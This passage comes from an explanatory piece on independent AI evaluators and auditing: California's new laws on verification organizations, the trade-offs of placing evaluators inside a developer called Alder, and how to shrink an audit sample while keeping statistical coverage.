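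Brundage and colleagues would also train academic researchers and create an accreditation system. California has begun building something similar. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the state's governor signed a law on standards for "independent verification organizations" in September 2026, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should define an adequate audit and require the most powerful AI developers to have evaluators working inside them.

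An evaluator inside Alder could learn about a new tool and reopen the scope before its release. But she might come to see problems as her colleagues there do, or hesitate to criticise people she works with every day. Alder could rotate its evaluators to reduce that risk, though every rotation would draw on the same small pool of qualified people.

While auditors remain scarce, Alder's auditor may have to reduce the scope. She should shrink the random sample before dropping any of the 12 critical customers, because their failures could do the most damage. With 149 sampled customers instead of 299, she would still have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 2% of the pool. The scope statement would then have to give the limit as 2%, or about 800 customers.
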